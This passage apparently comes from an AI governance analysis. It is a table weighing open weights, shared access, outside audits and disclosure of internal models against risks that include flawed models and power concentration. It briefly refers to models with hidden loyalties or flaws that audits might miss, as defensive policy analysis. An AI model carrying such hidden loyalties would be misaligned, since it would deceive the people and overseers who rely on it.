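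| **Open weights** | More people can look for flaws, but nobody can recall a dangerous model | Weakens the leaders' exclusive control and makes misuse easier | Spreads flaws that nobody can find or recall | Keeps prices low and scrutiny high, but needs strong defences against misuse |
| **Shared access** | More users may notice odd behaviour, though they all depend on the same flawed model | Probably the most useful policy here, because leaders lose their exclusive advantage | Adds little, since many people already have access | Helps defenders most with skills too dangerous for general release |
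| **Outside audits with internal access** | May find some flaws, but a clean result could give false confidence | Can reveal hidden loyalties; can't stop leaders from openly giving bad orders | Auditors may be too few, and a shared method could miss the same flaw everywhere | Works well if governments can make every developer take part |
| **Disclosure of internal models** | Reveals that a stronger model exists, but not whether it is safe | Gives courts, legislators and rivals time to respond before leaders can use a secret advantage | Could calm rivals who fear a hidden lead, or alarm those who learn that they are behind | Helps developers keep an agreement, but detailed disclosure may also spread dangerous methods |
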